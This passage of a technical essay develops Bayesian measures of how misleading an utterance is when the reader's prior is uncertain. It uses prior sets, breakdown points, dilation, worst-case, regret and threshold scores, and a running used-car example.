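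One commenter gives a version with people. Suppose only 2% of people ever lie, all of them evil. Of the truthful 98%, half are good and half are evil. You ask an evil liar "are you good?", and they say yes. Your probability for "evil liar" nearly doubles, to 3.9%, so the answer counts as informative if the states separate liars from other evil people. But your probability for "evil" falls from 51% to 3.9%. If you only wanted to know whether to trust this person, the answer misled you by 3.7 bits.

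### What to hold fixed

A measurer can call a result prior-free only after fixing everything that determines r. That includes the states and the question to score, the other things the speaker could have said and how much effort each takes, the speaker's motives as the reader sees them, and what the reader thinks the speaker assumes about the audience. If these stay the same while the reader's probabilities for the states vary, the theorems about r apply. The result then doesn't depend on the reader's prior about the car, for example, but it still depends on the reader's beliefs about the person describing it.

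Where the measurer can't fix one of these, knowing the range of likelihoods it allows may be enough. An utterance misleads every unsure reader if its lowest plausible likelihood in each false state is above its highest plausible likelihood in the true state. The engine sentence meets this condition when the car is bad. Whether it comes from an impartial assistant or a promoter, its likelihood is at most 0.2 for a bad car, at least 0.3 for a good one and at least 0.5 for an average one. So the sentence misleads any buyer who isn't already certain, even one who suspects that promoters mostly sell bad cars.

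## Scoring an utterance over a set of priors

A measurer who has fixed the likelihoods often has only partial knowledge of the reader's prior. For instance, a survey may show that buyers are mildly optimistic about a car model without showing how optimistic any one of them is. Choosing a single prior would assume more than the survey shows, while a prior-free verdict would ignore the survey. The measurer can instead calculate D for every prior the reader might plausibly have held and report the range. The set of priors represents the measurer's uncertainty about the one prior the reader actually has.

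### Reporting a range

The statistician I. J. Good was the first to argue that only a class of priors can express vague prior information, according to a short history in Sivaganesan's *Range of the Posterior Probability of an Interval* (1993). Peter Huber studied the range of a posterior probability over one such class in 1973, and James Berger revived Good's idea in 1984. Statisticians doing robust Bayesian analysis now check how much an answer changes as the prior varies over the class. If it hardly changes, they don't need to worry about the exact prior.

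In one of Sivaganesan's examples, a child scores 115 on an intelligence test. Scores vary around a child's true level with a standard deviation of 10, and the prior is that true levels vary around 100 with a standard deviation of 15. Sivaganesan allowed this prior to be 10% wrong, as long as it kept a single peak and a median of 100. The probability that the child's true level is above 100 then lies between 0.89 and 0.91, which is precise enough for most purposes.

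With misleadingness, the sign of the answer matters as well as its size, so there are three possible verdicts:

- The utterance is misleading throughout the set if D is positive for every prior in it.
- It is informative throughout the set if D is negative for every prior in it.
- Otherwise, the verdict is undetermined.

An undetermined verdict differs from a neutral one, because the utterance may have misled the reader badly without the measurer being able to tell.

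Pericchi (1998), in *Sets of Prior Probabilities and Bayesian Robustness*, distinguishes two ways to interpret a set of priors. It can be a collection of individually reasonable priors, or a reasonable collection whose members need not make sense individually. The first interpretation suits a reader who has a single, unknown prior. If the set contains a prior that nobody would hold, the range of scores will be too wide.

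### Why the corners are enough

Most sets contain infinitely many priors, but the measurer has to check only a few. D is the logarithm of the prior-weighted average of r. That average is linear in the prior, meaning that if one prior is a mixture of two others, its average is the same mixture of their averages. A set is convex if it contains every mixture of its members, and its corners are the members that are not mixtures of any others. Over a convex set with finitely many corners, a linear quantity is lowest at one corner and highest at another. So is D, because taking the logarithm doesn't change where these extremes are.

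Adding mixtures of its priors to a set therefore never widens the range. If a measurer can't decide whether a buyer is the optimist or the pessimist, the range for the engine sentence is −0.74 to +0.49 bits, with or without the priors in between.

This shortcut requires fixed likelihoods. For the airline passengers, r changed with the prior, so the average was not linear. The shortcut also fails for losses measured in percentage points. In the bad car example, if buyers have ruled out "average" and the prior on the truth is between 0.50 and 0.99, the losses at the two corners are 40 and 7 points, but a buyer who starts at 0.75 loses 50.

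One popular set is the epsilon-contamination set, which Berger and Berliner (1986), in *Robust Bayes and Empirical Bayes Analysis with ε-Contaminated Priors*, call an attractive way to model uncertainty about a prior. The measurer picks a base prior p and a number ε for how much error it might contain. The set then consists of every prior of the form

(1 − ε) × p + ε × q,

where q, the contamination, can be any prior at all. The corners are the priors that put all the contamination on one state. For the engine sentence about an average car, with the base prior (0.4, 0.4, 0.2) and ε = 0.2, they are:

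| Contamination on | Prior (good, average, bad) | Weighted average of r | D in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 0.52, 0.32, 0.16 | 1.288 | +0.37 |
| Average | 0.32, 0.52, 0.16 | 1.128 | +0.17 |
| Bad | 0.32, 0.32, 0.36 | 0.968 | −0.05 |

D runs from −0.05 to +0.37 bits, so the verdict is undetermined. The base prior alone gave +0.21 bits and a verdict of misleading.

Two utterances that are each undetermined can be informative together. Over the same set, the garage sentence scores between −0.12 and +0.21 bits. Suppose the assistant says both sentences, and buyers think that, for each kind of car, saying one doesn't change the probability of saying the other. The values of r then multiply, giving 1.08 for good, 1 for average and 0.36 for bad. The pair scores between −0.33 and −0.09 bits, so it is informative throughout the set. To judge a whole conversation, a measurer should therefore score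 it as a single utterance instead of combining the verdicts on its parts.

A set of priors can also rank utterances that the prior-free order leaves unranked. No prior in this set comes close to the 11-to-1 line, so the engine sentence is more misleading than the full sentence under every prior in the set. The measurer should again compare the two scores prior by prior, because comparing the ranges can hide a clear result. The full sentence scores between −0.87 and −0.56 bits, and the reworded version, whose r is 0.3 in both false states, scores between −0.93 and −0.59. These ranges overlap almost completely, although the reworded version is better for every unsure reader.

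### The breakdown point

Instead of choosing ε, the measurer can ask how large it must be before the verdict is no longer secure. This value is the breakdown point. Write A for the weighted average of r under the base prior. If A is above 1, the contamination that does most to overturn the verdict puts everything on the state with the smallest r. The verdict breaks down when

(1 − ε) × A + ε × (smallest r) = 1,

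so ε = (A − 1) / (A − smallest r).

For the engine sentence, this is (1.16 − 1) / (1.16 − 0.2) = 1/6. The contaminated prior is then (1/3, 1/3, 1/3), the neutral reader's prior. If A is below 1, the same reasoning with the largest r gives (1 − A) / (largest r − A).

The neutral reader's prior is 0.13 away from the base prior in total variation, slightly more than the safe distance of 0.1 found earlier. The safety test allows for probability moving straight from "good" to "bad", but contamination takes probability from every state in proportion to how probable that state was.

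The breakdown point for the optimist's prior is 1/3, twice as high. If the car is bad, the smallest r and the breakdown point are both 1, whatever the base prior. A breakdown point of 1 means the verdict is prior-free, since the sentence would not be informative even if the measurer were completely wrong about the prior. Rankings have breakdown points too. Starting from the base prior (0.4, 0.4, 0.2), the engine sentence ranks as worse than the full sentence until ε reaches 0.81. The measurer can therefore be much surer that the assistant chose the worse of the two sentences than that the chosen sentence misled the buyer.

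### Sets built from odds

People often find it easier to compare two possibilities than to give each a probability. Under the base prior, "good" is as likely as "average", and "bad" is half as likely. Suppose the measurer thinks each of these odds could be off by a factor of up to 2 in either direction. D then ranges from −0.25 to +0.52 bits. The range is wide because the two errors can combine, so "good" could be anywhere from half to eight times as likely as "bad".

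A density-ratio set restricts the odds between every pair of states. DeRoberts and Hartigan (1981), in *Bayesian Inference Using Intervals of Measures*, developed the idea of putting a lower and an upper bound on each state's weight. For example, the measurer could multiply each of the base weights 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2 by any number from 1 to 2 and then rescale them to sum to 1. The odds between any two states can then differ from the base odds by at most a factor of 2, and D ranges from 0 to +0.43 bits. The verdict first fails at a factor of 2 because the base prior makes "good" twice as likely as "bad".

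These sets keep their size when the reader learns something. An utterance multiplies the lower and upper bounds on a state's weight by the same likelihood, so they stay a factor of 2 apart. DeRobertis and Hartigan proved in general that Bayes' rule turns an interval of prior measures into a similar interval of posterior measures. Intervals for the odds against the truth also keep the same ratio between their ends, since r multiplies both.

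A contamination set changes size. After the utterance, the weight on the contamination is

ε × A(q) / [(1 − ε) × A(p) + ε × A(q)],

where A(p) and A(q) are the utterance's average likelihoods under the base prior and the contamination. With ε = 0.2, the engine sentence raises this weight to 0.28 if the contamination was all on "good" and lowers it to 0.04 if it was all on "bad". The growth is greatest when the utterance is surprising under the base prior. For a buyer whom the measurer believes to be almost certain that the car is bad, with a base prior of (0.05, 0.05, 0.90), an ε of 0.1 on "good" grows to 0.38.

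Sivaganesan gives an example of the same effect, again with ε = 0.1. The probability that a nominal 95% interval contained the true value ranged from 0.945 to 0.951 when the observation was close to what the base prior predicted, and from 0.861 to 0.963 when it was far from the prediction. Some extra width is reasonable here, because an utterance that was unlikely under the measurer's model of the buyer is a sign that the model may be wrong.

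The same nominal error can mean different things in different sets, so a report that the prior "could be 20% wrong" needs to name the kind of set. Miranda, Montes and Destercke (2019), in *A Unifying Frame for Neighbourhood and Distortion Models*, show that many such sets are neighbourhoods of a base probability, each with its own notion of distance. Their slides, *Comparison of distortion models*, rate the constant odds ratio model, a density-ratio set, as the most precise but the worst behaved mathematically, and the contamination set as the best behaved. If a density-ratio set allows the odds between two states to fall by up to 20%, the engine sentence scores between +0.14 and +0.28 bits, so it is misleading under every prior in the set. With 20% contamination, its verdict was undetermined.

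### Working backwards from the verdict

A measurer can also start from the verdict, find the priors that would overturn it, and ask whether anyone plausibly holds one. This method is called reverse-Bayes analysis. *Reverse-Bayes methods for evidence assessment and research synthesis* (Held, Matthews and colleagues, 2021) traces it to a calculation about extrasensory perception that Good published in 1950. Guessing n random digits in a row correctly is 10^n times as likely for someone with a power that never fails as for someone without it. After 20 correct guesses, anyone whose prior odds on the power were above 1 in 10^20 should think it more likely than not. After three, anyone whose prior odds were below 1 in 1,000 can still reject it. The calculation shows believers and sceptics which priors they have to defend, although they will never agree on one.

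A prior overturns the verdict on the engine sentence about an average car if and only if it makes "bad" more likely than "good". Many people think this of used cars, so the verdict is weak. To overturn the ranking of the engine sentence against the full one, a buyer must think "bad" is more than 11 times as likely as "good", and few people who think that would still consider buying the car. This argument doesn't require a base prior or a value for ε.

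Researchers use the same method to challenge published findings. *The sceptical Bayes factor for the assessment of replication success* (2020) finds a prior sceptical enough to make an original study unconvincing, then uses it to judge whether a replication succeeded. The equivalent for an utterance is to find the priors that would overturn the verdict, then survey buyers on the one question that separates those priors from the rest.

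Some statisticians object that running Bayes' theorem backwards lets people cheat by choosing whatever prior gives the conclusion they want. Held and colleagues answer that cheating is not inevitable, and that researchers can check the resulting prior against existing knowledge. The danger is real in disputes about misleading claims, because a seller's lawyer can find a prior that overturns any verdict that isn't prior-free. Producing such a prior proves nothing unless the lawyer also shows that actual buyers might have held it.

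Bayes' theorem in reverse is also useful when the measurer can question buyers only after they have heard the utterance. Dividing each posterior probability by the likelihood, and rescaling, recovers the prior. D then follows directly from the posterior:

D = −log2 [ sum over all states of P(s | u) / r(s) ].

A buyer who assigns 0.62 to good, 0.34 to average and 0.03 to bad gets the earlier score of 0.21 bits, before rounding. But dividing by r magnifies small errors in the probabilities of states that the utterance made unlikely. If the buyer instead reports 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10, the score becomes −0.18 bits. The formula multiplies the extra seven percentage points on "bad" by five, which is enough to change the score's sign.

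### The choice of set is a judgement

Including every possible prior avoids arguments about which ones to include. D then runs from log2 of the smallest r to log2 of the largest, which for the engine sentence is −2.32 to +0.85 bits. The sign of D is undetermined unless the verdict was already prior-free. The upper limit is still worth reporting because it means the sentence can't have reduced anyone's probability for the truth by more than a factor of 1.8.

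That is more than the set of all priors usually provides. Pericchi notes that this set generally leads to posterior probabilities anywhere from 0 to 1. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) discusses the resulting problem of belief inertia, in which someone whose probability for a hypothesis could be anything from 0 to 1 remains in that position after any ordinary evidence. The statistician Peter Walley accepts this as a natural result of a trivial starting point, while the philosopher Susanna Rinard argues that total ignorance is never a legitimate state of belief. A measure of misleadingness should therefore calculate D for each prior before taking the range. The buyer's probability for "average" could be anything from 0 to 1 both before and after the engine sentence, so comparing those two ranges would suggest that the sentence had no effect.

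Choosing any smaller set requires a judgement. With ε = 0.15, the engine sentence is misleading throughout the set, and with ε = 0.2 the verdict is undetermined. Reporting the breakdown point avoids choosing ε, but the measurer must still choose the base prior and the permitted contaminations, and the second choice can determine the verdict. Berger and Berliner also study contaminations that are symmetric with a single peak. If the contamination must be symmetric around "average", it gives equal probability to "good" and "bad", so its average r is exactly 1. With ε = 0.2, D is then 0.17 bits for every prior in the set, and the breakdown point rises from 1/6 to 1. The verdict looks this robust only because the restriction excludes every buyer who thinks "bad" more likely than "good".

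According to Pericchi, Berger wanted a class of priors to be easy to elicit and interpret, easy to compute with, extensible to larger problems, and big enough to reflect the real uncertainty. A measurer who wants a clear verdict will be tempted to choose a class that is too small. Using a set of priors still requires judgement, but it turns a dispute about the verdict into one about whether certain buyers exist, which a survey can help settle.

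### When tiny changes reverse the conclusion

A harsher criticism is that small changes to a Bayesian model can sometimes produce any conclusion. *On the Brittleness of Bayesian Inference* (Owhadi, Scovel and Sullivan, 2013) reports that Bayesian methods are robust when the number of possible outcomes is finite but can be brittle when the data are continuous and measured very finely. Two people with almost identical models can then see the same data and reach opposite conclusions.

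In one example, the task is to estimate the mean of an unknown distribution on a scale from 0 to 1 after a single observation at 0.5. Two models are identical except that the second makes observations in a tiny interval around 0.5 almost impossible unless the mean is close to 1. Before the observation, both models put the mean at about 0.5. Afterwards, the first still does, but the second puts it close to 1.

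With three grades of car and fixed likelihoods, a small change in the prior changes the average likelihood only slightly, so D is not brittle in this way. But the example changes how likely the data are, and that can happen with utterances too. Suppose the measurer scores the exact wording of a sentence, which might have a probability of one in a million for any kind of car. A reader whose expectations differ by one part in a million, too little for any survey to detect, could consider that wording impossible for an average car, which would make D infinite.

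The remedy is to describe the utterance more coarsely, for example as "praises the engine and mentions no fault". Its probability is then large enough that small errors don't matter. Owhadi and Scovel agree, in the comments on their update to *On the Brittleness of Bayesian Inference*, that dividing a continuous scale coarsely enough restores robustness, but this somewhat limits how close the conclusions can get to the truth.

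Owhadi and colleagues argue that worst-case priors always depend on the data in robust Bayesian analysis, so anyone who rejects them as contrived for that reason must reject the whole approach. The worst cases also make the data very improbable, so they tried requiring the probability of the data to stay within a factor α of a fixed value under every hypothesis. In their example, the highest possible estimate before seeing the data was 0.5. With α = 1 it stays at 0.5, because nobody can learn anything from the data. The estimate can reach 0.8 with α = 2 and 0.99 with α = 10.

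The same limit applies to D. If every likelihood is within a factor α of a common value, r lies between 1/α² and α². For α = 2, an utterance can mislead or inform by at most 2 bits, and for α = 1 it can do neither.

In a comment on the update, Christian Hennig suggests that Bayesians could avoid the troublesome priors because they look silly. Owhadi and Scovel largely accept this when the model is correct and its parameters lie in a bounded range. When the model is wrong, they say, even a smooth and sensible prior may not be robust. A simple model of how people interpret sentences will be wrong in some respects, so anyone scoring an utterance should vary the likelihoods as well as the prior.

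### When every reply leaves the reader less sure

An observation can widen a range of probabilities whatever its outcome. Wasserman and Seidenfeld (1994), in *The dilation phenomenon in robust Bayesian inference*, call this dilation and illustrate it with two tosses of a coin. Each toss has a probability of 1/2 of landing heads, but you know nothing about how the tosses are related. They might be independent, always match, or always differ. A friend tells you how the first toss landed. Whichever result your friend reports, your probability for heads on the second toss widens from exactly 1/2 to the whole range from 0 to 1.

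Dilation can also occur when the likelihoods are fixed. Suppose a buyer has read that 40% of cars of this model are average, but doesn't know how the other 60% divide between good and bad. The assistant will either say the engine sentence or stay silent, and the car is average. If the buyer's prior puts all of the 60% on "good", the engine sentence lowers the probability of "average" to 0.27. If it puts all of the 60% on "bad", the sentence raises that probability to 0.77. Silence has likelihoods of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9 for good, average and bad cars, so it produces the same range with the two cases swapped. Whether the assistant speaks or stays silent, the buyer's probability of "average" changes from exactly 0.40 to a range from 0.27 to 0.77.

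The shape of the set determines whether dilation is possible. Wasserman and Seidenfeld prove that among neighbourhoods of a uniform distribution on an interval, only density-ratio sets never dilate. A contamination set around any smooth distribution on a line dilates for some pair of events, however small ε is.

Whether an utterance that causes dilation misleads depends on whose uncertainty the set of priors represents. Wasserman and Seidenfeld adopt the philosopher Isaac Levi's distinction between imprecise probabilities, where someone has a definite opinion that nobody has fully specified, and indeterminate ones, where there is no definite opinion to specify. If the buyer has a definite prior that the measurer doesn't know, the buyer's own probability hasn't dilated. The engine sentence moved it to a single value, which the measurer can't determine. D lies between −0.94 and +0.57 bits,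 so the verdict is undetermined.

If the buyer's own opinion is indeterminate, the buyer has gone from a definite probability to a vague one. The philosopher Roger White thinks this shows that something is wrong with representing beliefs by sets. In his view, a buyer who knows that either reply will lead to the range from 0.27 to 0.77 should already hold that range. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy responds that each prior in the set equals the average of its possible posteriors, and that the set the buyer holds after one reply differs from the set they would hold after the other, even if the ranges match. In a published comment on Wasserman and Seidenfeld's paper, Constantinos Goutis argues that the new information only reveals uncertainty that was already there, and Wasserman and Seidenfeld agree. The car buyer never knew how the 60% was divided, but this didn't affect the probability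 of "average" until the assistant replied.

Goutis's argument is a good reason not to call dilation misleading, and the scores support it. When the car is average, the assistant is equally likely to mention the engine or stay silent. A buyer with the whole 60% on "good" scores +0.57 bits after one reply and −0.94 after the other, an average of −0.19. The average is the same with the 60% on "bad", and zero with an even split. No way of dividing the 60% gives a positive average, so under no prior in the set does the buyer expect to lose accuracy by listening.

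Dilation can still be a problem for someone who has to act. Good proved that a person with a single prior should never refuse free information before deciding, and Wasserman and Seidenfeld point out that dilation conflicts with this result. They mention two researchers who found dilation in an expert system, a program that gives specialist advice, and suggested not collecting the information that caused it.

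Eva and Stern, in *Comparative Opinion Loss*, show that similar losses of opinion count as rational under a much broader class of theories. Gong and Meng (2017), in *Judicious Judgment Meets Unsettling Updating*, point out that people who use a set of probabilities must choose an updating rule, and that some choices have troubling results, including dilation. Bradley and Steele, in *Uncertainty, learning, and the “Problem” of dilation*, examine whether changing the rule or restricting the permitted sets would avoid dilation.

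A measurer who considers the buyer's opinion indeterminate should therefore report the widening separately from D. Silence would have had the same effect, but the full sentence would have prevented it. That sentence's r is 0.33 for both good and bad cars, so it raises the buyer's probability for "average" from 0.40 to 0.67, no matter how the other 60% is divided.

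## Worst-case, average and threshold scores across readers

When an assistant gives the same answer to thousands of buyers, the optimist and the pessimist are both actual buyers, each with a score, rather than two guesses about one person. Even with a perfect survey of buyers' beliefs, the measurer would have many scores and would still need to decide how to reduce them to one number.

Suppose the car is average, and 50% of buyers are optimists, 30% are neutral readers and 20% are pessimists. These buyers form a reader family, with the percentages as weights. There are four common ways to summarise their scores:

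- The average multiplies each group's D by its share of the family and adds up the results.
- The worst case is the highest D in the family.
- The threshold share is the percentage of readers whose D is above a set amount. At 0.25 bits, the amount used here, a reader has lost about 16% of the probability they gave to the truth.
- The largest regret compares what the speaker said with what else the speaker could have said. A reader's regret is their D for the utterance minus their D for the best available utterance for that reader, and the measurer takes the highest regret in the family.

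For the engine sentence, the average is 0.5 × 0.485 + 0.3 × 0 − 0.2 × 0.737 = 0.10 bits. If the assistant could have said the full sentence instead, the optimists' regret is 0.485 + 0.907 = 1.39 bits.

| Sentence | Average | Worst case | Share above 0.25 bits | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engine | +0.10 | +0.49 (optimists) | 50% | 1.39 (optimists) |
| Garage | +0.03 | +0.53 (pessimists) | 20% | 1.43 (pessimists) |
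| Full | −0.89 | −0.85 (neutral readers) | 0% | 0 |

The engine sentence is more misleading than the garage sentence by the average and the threshold share, but less misleading by the worst case and the largest regret. The full sentence is the least misleading by all four measures because it is the least misleading for each of the three groups. *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026) reports a consensus among decision theorists that choices should respect this kind of dominance, and describes choosing among undominated options as the hard part of decision-making. The choice of rule matters only for pairs that readers rank differently, like the engine and garage sentences.

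### Gains that cancel losses

The average is the score a randomly chosen buyer can expect. It takes every reader into account and, like D, adds up over a conversation. Worst cases don't add up, as the engine and garage sentences show. Their worst cases are 0.49 and 0.53 bits separately but −0.02 bits together, because optimists lose from one sentence and pessimists from the other, and each group gains more than it loses overall.

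The drawback of averaging is that one buyer's gain can cancel another's loss. The engine sentence helps two pessimists about as much as it hurts three optimists. If 50% of buyers were optimists and 40% were pessimists, its average would be −0.05 bits, and it would count as informative while misleading half its audience. A pessimist's improved beliefs don't help an optimist who overpays. A measurer who objects to this can count gains as zero before averaging, which gives 0.24 bits for the engine sentence and 0.16 for the garage sentence.

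An average also requires a weight for each type of reader. With neutral readers fixed at 30% of buyers, the garage sentence has the higher average if optimists make up less than 47%. A survey error of four percentage points could therefore reverse the ranking.

Scoring one average buyer, whose prior is the average of everyone's, can overstate the buyers' average score but never understate it, because the logarithm of an average is never below the average of the logarithms. For this family, the averaged prior is (0.42, 0.31, 0.27), and the engine sentence scores 0.16 bits instead of 0.10. In a family with equal numbers of optimists and pessimists, the average buyer's score is exactly zero, but the real buyers' scores average −0.13 bits.

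### The worst-off reader

The worst-case score needs no weights across readers, and it is a bound that holds for every reader. The full sentence's worst case is −0.85 bits, so the sentence multiplies each buyer's probability for the truth by at least 1.8.

Statisticians write Γ (gamma) for a family of plausible priors, and a Γ-minimax rule picks the option that does best under the least favourable prior in the family. *Γ-Minimax*, a tutorial chapter, places this approach between Bayesian methods, which use a single prior, and minimax methods, which use none. In the car example, if the family contains only one reader, the worst case is that reader's D. The worst case over every possible reader is 0.85 bits for both the engine and garage sentences, so the rule can't separate them.

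Between these extremes, one eccentric reader can determine the worst-case score. Adding a single buyer with the prior (0.98, 0.01, 0.01), who is almost certain that the car is good, raises the worst case for the engine sentence to 0.83 bits but leaves the garage sentence at 0.53, which reverses their order. The scores are the same whether such buyers are one in ten or one in ten million. Manski (2019), in *Econometrics For Decision Making*, recalls that the statistician Leonard Savage called the worst-case criterion "ultrapessimistic".

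Puppe and Schlag (2007) find that someone who accepts the usual axioms for this criterion may ignore states whose payoffs are always lower than those in all other states, but not if the payoffs overlap. By analogy, a measurer could leave out a reader who ends up worse off than every other reader whatever the assistant says. The eccentric buyer doesn't qualify, because the garage sentence scores −0.70 bits for that buyer, the best result in the family.

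The worst-case score makes most sense when readers have to act together. *Persuasion with unknown beliefs* (Kosterina, 2022) describes a model by Laclau and Renou that suits a speaker who needs unanimous support from a committee whose members hold different priors. If any member can block a decision, misleading one of them may be enough to spoil it, however much the utterance helps the others.

For a large audience of separate buyers, it is usually better to trim the family first. One way is to trim by belief, for example by leaving out anyone who gives some grade a probability below 0.05, which removes the same people for every sentence. Athey and Levin (2001) give a reason to trim in *The Value of Information in Monotone Decision Problems*, which compares sources of information for whole families of decision-makers. A larger family agrees on fewer comparisons, and a family with every possible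 prior can be too sensitive, because any two states might be the only ones that matter to someone. Behaviour can also show which priors to remove. *Data-Driven Persuasion* (2025) considers only priors consistent with what people have already done. For instance, a buyer who freely accepted an even-money bet that the car was good must have given this a probability of at least one half.

The other way is to trim by score, setting aside a fixed percentage of the worst-off readers under each sentence and reporting the highest remaining score, which is a quantile. In the car family, setting aside 10% changes neither score, and the garage sentence is still worse, at 0.53 bits against 0.49. Setting aside 25% removes all the pessimists from the garage sentence's score, which drops to 0.18, while the engine sentence stays at 0.49 and becomes the worse of the two. Because the percentage can change which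 sentence scores worse, the measurer should fix it before calculating any scores.

### Preparing for the worst, then using the best guess

*Preparing for the Worst But Hoping for the Best* (Dworczak and Pavan, 2022) proposes a two-part rule for Bayesian persuasion, the economic study of how a sender can influence a receiver by committing in advance to a way of releasing information. The rule uses the worst case to narrow the options, then a best guess to choose among those that remain.

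Their example is a prosecutor who wants the longest possible sentence. The defendant is innocent with probability 1/2, and guilty of a misdemeanour or a felony with probability 1/4 each. The judge convicts if the probability of guilt is at least 2/3, and gives the maximum sentence if a guilty defendant is at least as likely to have committed a felony as a misdemeanour. Sentences run from 2 to 10 years. The prosecutor expects to be the only source of evidence, but a hostile witness might appear.

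| Prosecutor's policy | Expected years if no witness appears | Expected years in the worst case |
|---|---|---|
| Clear half of innocent defendants, call everyone else guilty | 7.5 | 0 |
| Reveal everything | 3 | 3 |
| Clear all innocent defendants, don't say which crime the others committed | 5 | 3 |

Clearing only half of the innocent defendants leaves the judge's probability of guilt at exactly 2/3 for everyone else. A witness who occasionally reveals a felony can push the probability in the remaining cases just below 2/3, and the judge then acquits nearly everyone. The other two policies both guarantee 3 years, and the two-part rule picks the one that gives 5 years if no witness appears. A rule that used only the worst case would also allow revealing everything, even though the other policy does at least as well in every scenario.

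In the car example, the measurer can take the worst case over all possible readers and the average over the actual family. The engine and garage sentences then tie at 0.85 bits in the worst case, and the engine sentence ranks as more misleading because its average is higher. If the worst case covers only the three groups of buyers, the garage sentence ranks as more misleading because its worst-case score is 0.04 bits higher, and the averages are not used.

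A less rigid alternative is a weighted sum of the two numbers. Dworczak and Pavan prove that, under mild conditions, this sum gives the same solutions as the two-part rule once the weight on the worst case is large enough. For the engine and garage sentences, with the worst case taken over the three groups, that weight must be above 0.60. *An axiomatic model of robust Bayesian persuasion* (2026) gives axioms for a model inspired by theirs, in which the sender judges each policy by the worst of several ways it might turn out in practice.

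These models also predict how speakers behave when they don't know what their audience believes. Kosterina's prosecutor doesn't know which judge will hear the case, and plans for whichever prior in an epsilon-contamination set is worst for the prosecution. A prosecutor who shared the judge's prior would recommend conviction in every case above some level of guilt and in none below it. Kosterina's prosecutor hedges by recommending conviction in more kinds of case but with a lower probability. As a result, the judge may sometimes convict completely innocent defendants, which would never happen with a shared prior.

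The judge is still better off facing a prosecutor who doesn't know the judge's prior than one who knows it exactly. But Kosterina shows that making the uninformed prosecutor even less certain of the prior can hurt both sides. Hiding an audience's beliefs from a speaker therefore protects the audience to some extent, but hiding more doesn't always help.

### Regret and the list of alternatives

In *Weighted Sets of Probabilities and Minimax Weighted Expected Regret*, Halpern and Leung (2012) describe a delivery robot that falls down a flight of stairs while carrying 1,000 cupcakes and breaks one or ten of them. The client will accept one broken cupcake but not ten. Continuing the delivery earns 10,000 if one is broken and loses 10,000 if ten are. Going back for new cupcakes earns 0 either way. Opening the box to check costs 4,999, so the robot earns 5,001 if one is broken and loses 4,999 if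 ten are.

Going back has the best worst case, because the robot never loses anything by it. But if only one cupcake is broken, the robot gives up 10,000 by going back, and if ten are broken, it loses 10,000 by carrying on. Checking has the smallest maximum regret, because it is never more than 4,999 short of the best choice.

For an utterance, the prior probability of the truth cancels out of the subtraction, which leaves

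regret = log2 [ P(t | best available utterance) / P(t | u) ].

Like Sobel's definition of deception, regret therefore compares two posteriors. A reader can have positive regret even after an utterance that informed them. Suppose the assistant could have said "the car is average" and buyers would have believed it. Each buyer's regret is then their remaining surprisal at the truth, so the pessimist's regret for the engine sentence is 1 bit, even though the sentence raised their probability of "average" to 0.50. Conversely, if everything the speaker could say would mislead a reader, the least misleading option has zero regret for that reader.

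The best argument for regret is that it ignores readers whom nobody could have helped. In *Persuasion without Priors*, Parakhonyak and Sobolev (2025) consider a car seller who designs a test drive without knowing what the buyer thinks of the car. The worst case cannot rank the test drives, because some buyers might be impossible to persuade, and every test drive then has the same worst result. Those buyers cause no regret, since even a seller who knew their beliefs would have failed. Parakhonyak and Sobolev say that their approach is valid for a population of receivers with an unknown mix of types, an interpretation the worst case doesn't have. They also find that a seller who is slightly unsure of the buyer's beliefs is more truthful than one who knows them, but one who is very unsure may be less truthful.

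Regret can still be high for a reader with an unusual prior. The buyer who was almost certain that the car was good would have learned a lot from the full sentence, so that buyer's regret for the engine sentence is 2.38 bits.

The usual objection to regret is that it depends on which alternatives the measurer lists. Suppose the assistant could also say "the maker has received complaints about this model", and buyers give this sentence a likelihood of 0 if the car is good, 0.3 if it is average and 0.75 if it is bad. The table shows how the largest regret changes with the third sentence on the list.

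| Sentence | No third sentence | Full sentence | Complaints sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engine | 0.74 | 1.39 | 1.35 |
| Garage | 1.26 | 1.43 | 1.26 |
| Third sentence | – | 0 | 1.58 |

When only the engine and garage sentences are available, the engine sentence has the smaller regret. When the complaints sentence is added, the garage sentence has the smallest regret of the three, even though nobody following this rule would choose the complaints sentence. The ranking changes because the complaints sentence would have helped the optimists a great deal, which raises their regret for the engine sentence.

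Manski argues that this isn't a sound reason to reject minimax regret. When one option has the smallest maximum regret, no other option dominates it, so the rule doesn't lead to a plainly bad choice. The reversal also can't occur when all the buyers share one prior, because regret then differs from D by the same amount for every sentence. *Axioms for minimax regret choice correspondences* (Stoye, 2011) uses such reversals to identify ambiguity, meaning that the chooser has no single set of probabilities in mind. But a seller and a regulator are likely to disagree about what the seller could have said, so a measurer who reports regret should publish the list of sentences considered.

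Halpern and Leung also account for rare readers. They attach a weight to each prior, multiply its regret by the weight, and take the maximum. If we use the buyers' shares as weights, scaled so that the largest is 1, optimists get a weight of 1, neutral readers 0.6 and pessimists 0.4. With the full sentence available, the largest weighted regret is 1.39 bits for the engine sentence and 0.66 for the garage sentence, which reverses the unweighted ranking.

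*Weighted regret-based likelihood* (2013) mentions difficulties in weighting the worst case in a similar way. Regret is never negative, so a small weight always makes a reader matter less. Weighting goes wrong with D because D can be negative. Multiplying −0.91 by 0.4 gives −0.36, which makes the pessimists look like the readers who gained least from the full sentence.

### How many misled readers are too many?

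The share of readers whose score exceeds a threshold is easy to explain, and a survey can estimate it without measuring every score exactly. Some readers' gains don't cancel others' losses, and a few readers with unusual priors can't change the share much. It is closely related to a quantile, since at most 10% of readers score above 0.25 bits exactly when the 90th-percentile score is at most 0.25 bits.

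The threshold score's weakness is that it ignores how far above the threshold readers are. If the engine sentence misled the optimists by 3 bits instead of 0.49, the share of readers above the threshold would still be 50%. The ranking can also depend on where the threshold is set.

| Threshold | Engine | Garage |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 bits | 50% | 50% |
| 0.25 bits | 50% | 20% |
| 0.50 bits | 0% | 20% |

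A measurer can reduce both problems by reporting the share at several thresholds, along with the average score of the readers above each one.

US advertising law has used a threshold share for decades. The Federal Trade Commission's policy statement on deception (FTC, 1983) treats a material practice as deceptive if it misleads a "significant minority of reasonable consumers". An interpretation can be reasonable even if most consumers don't share it. If an advertisement conveys two meanings to reasonable consumers and one is false, the seller is liable for the false one, however many people understood the other. A seller would therefore not be able to defend the engine sentence by pointing to the pessimists' gains from it.

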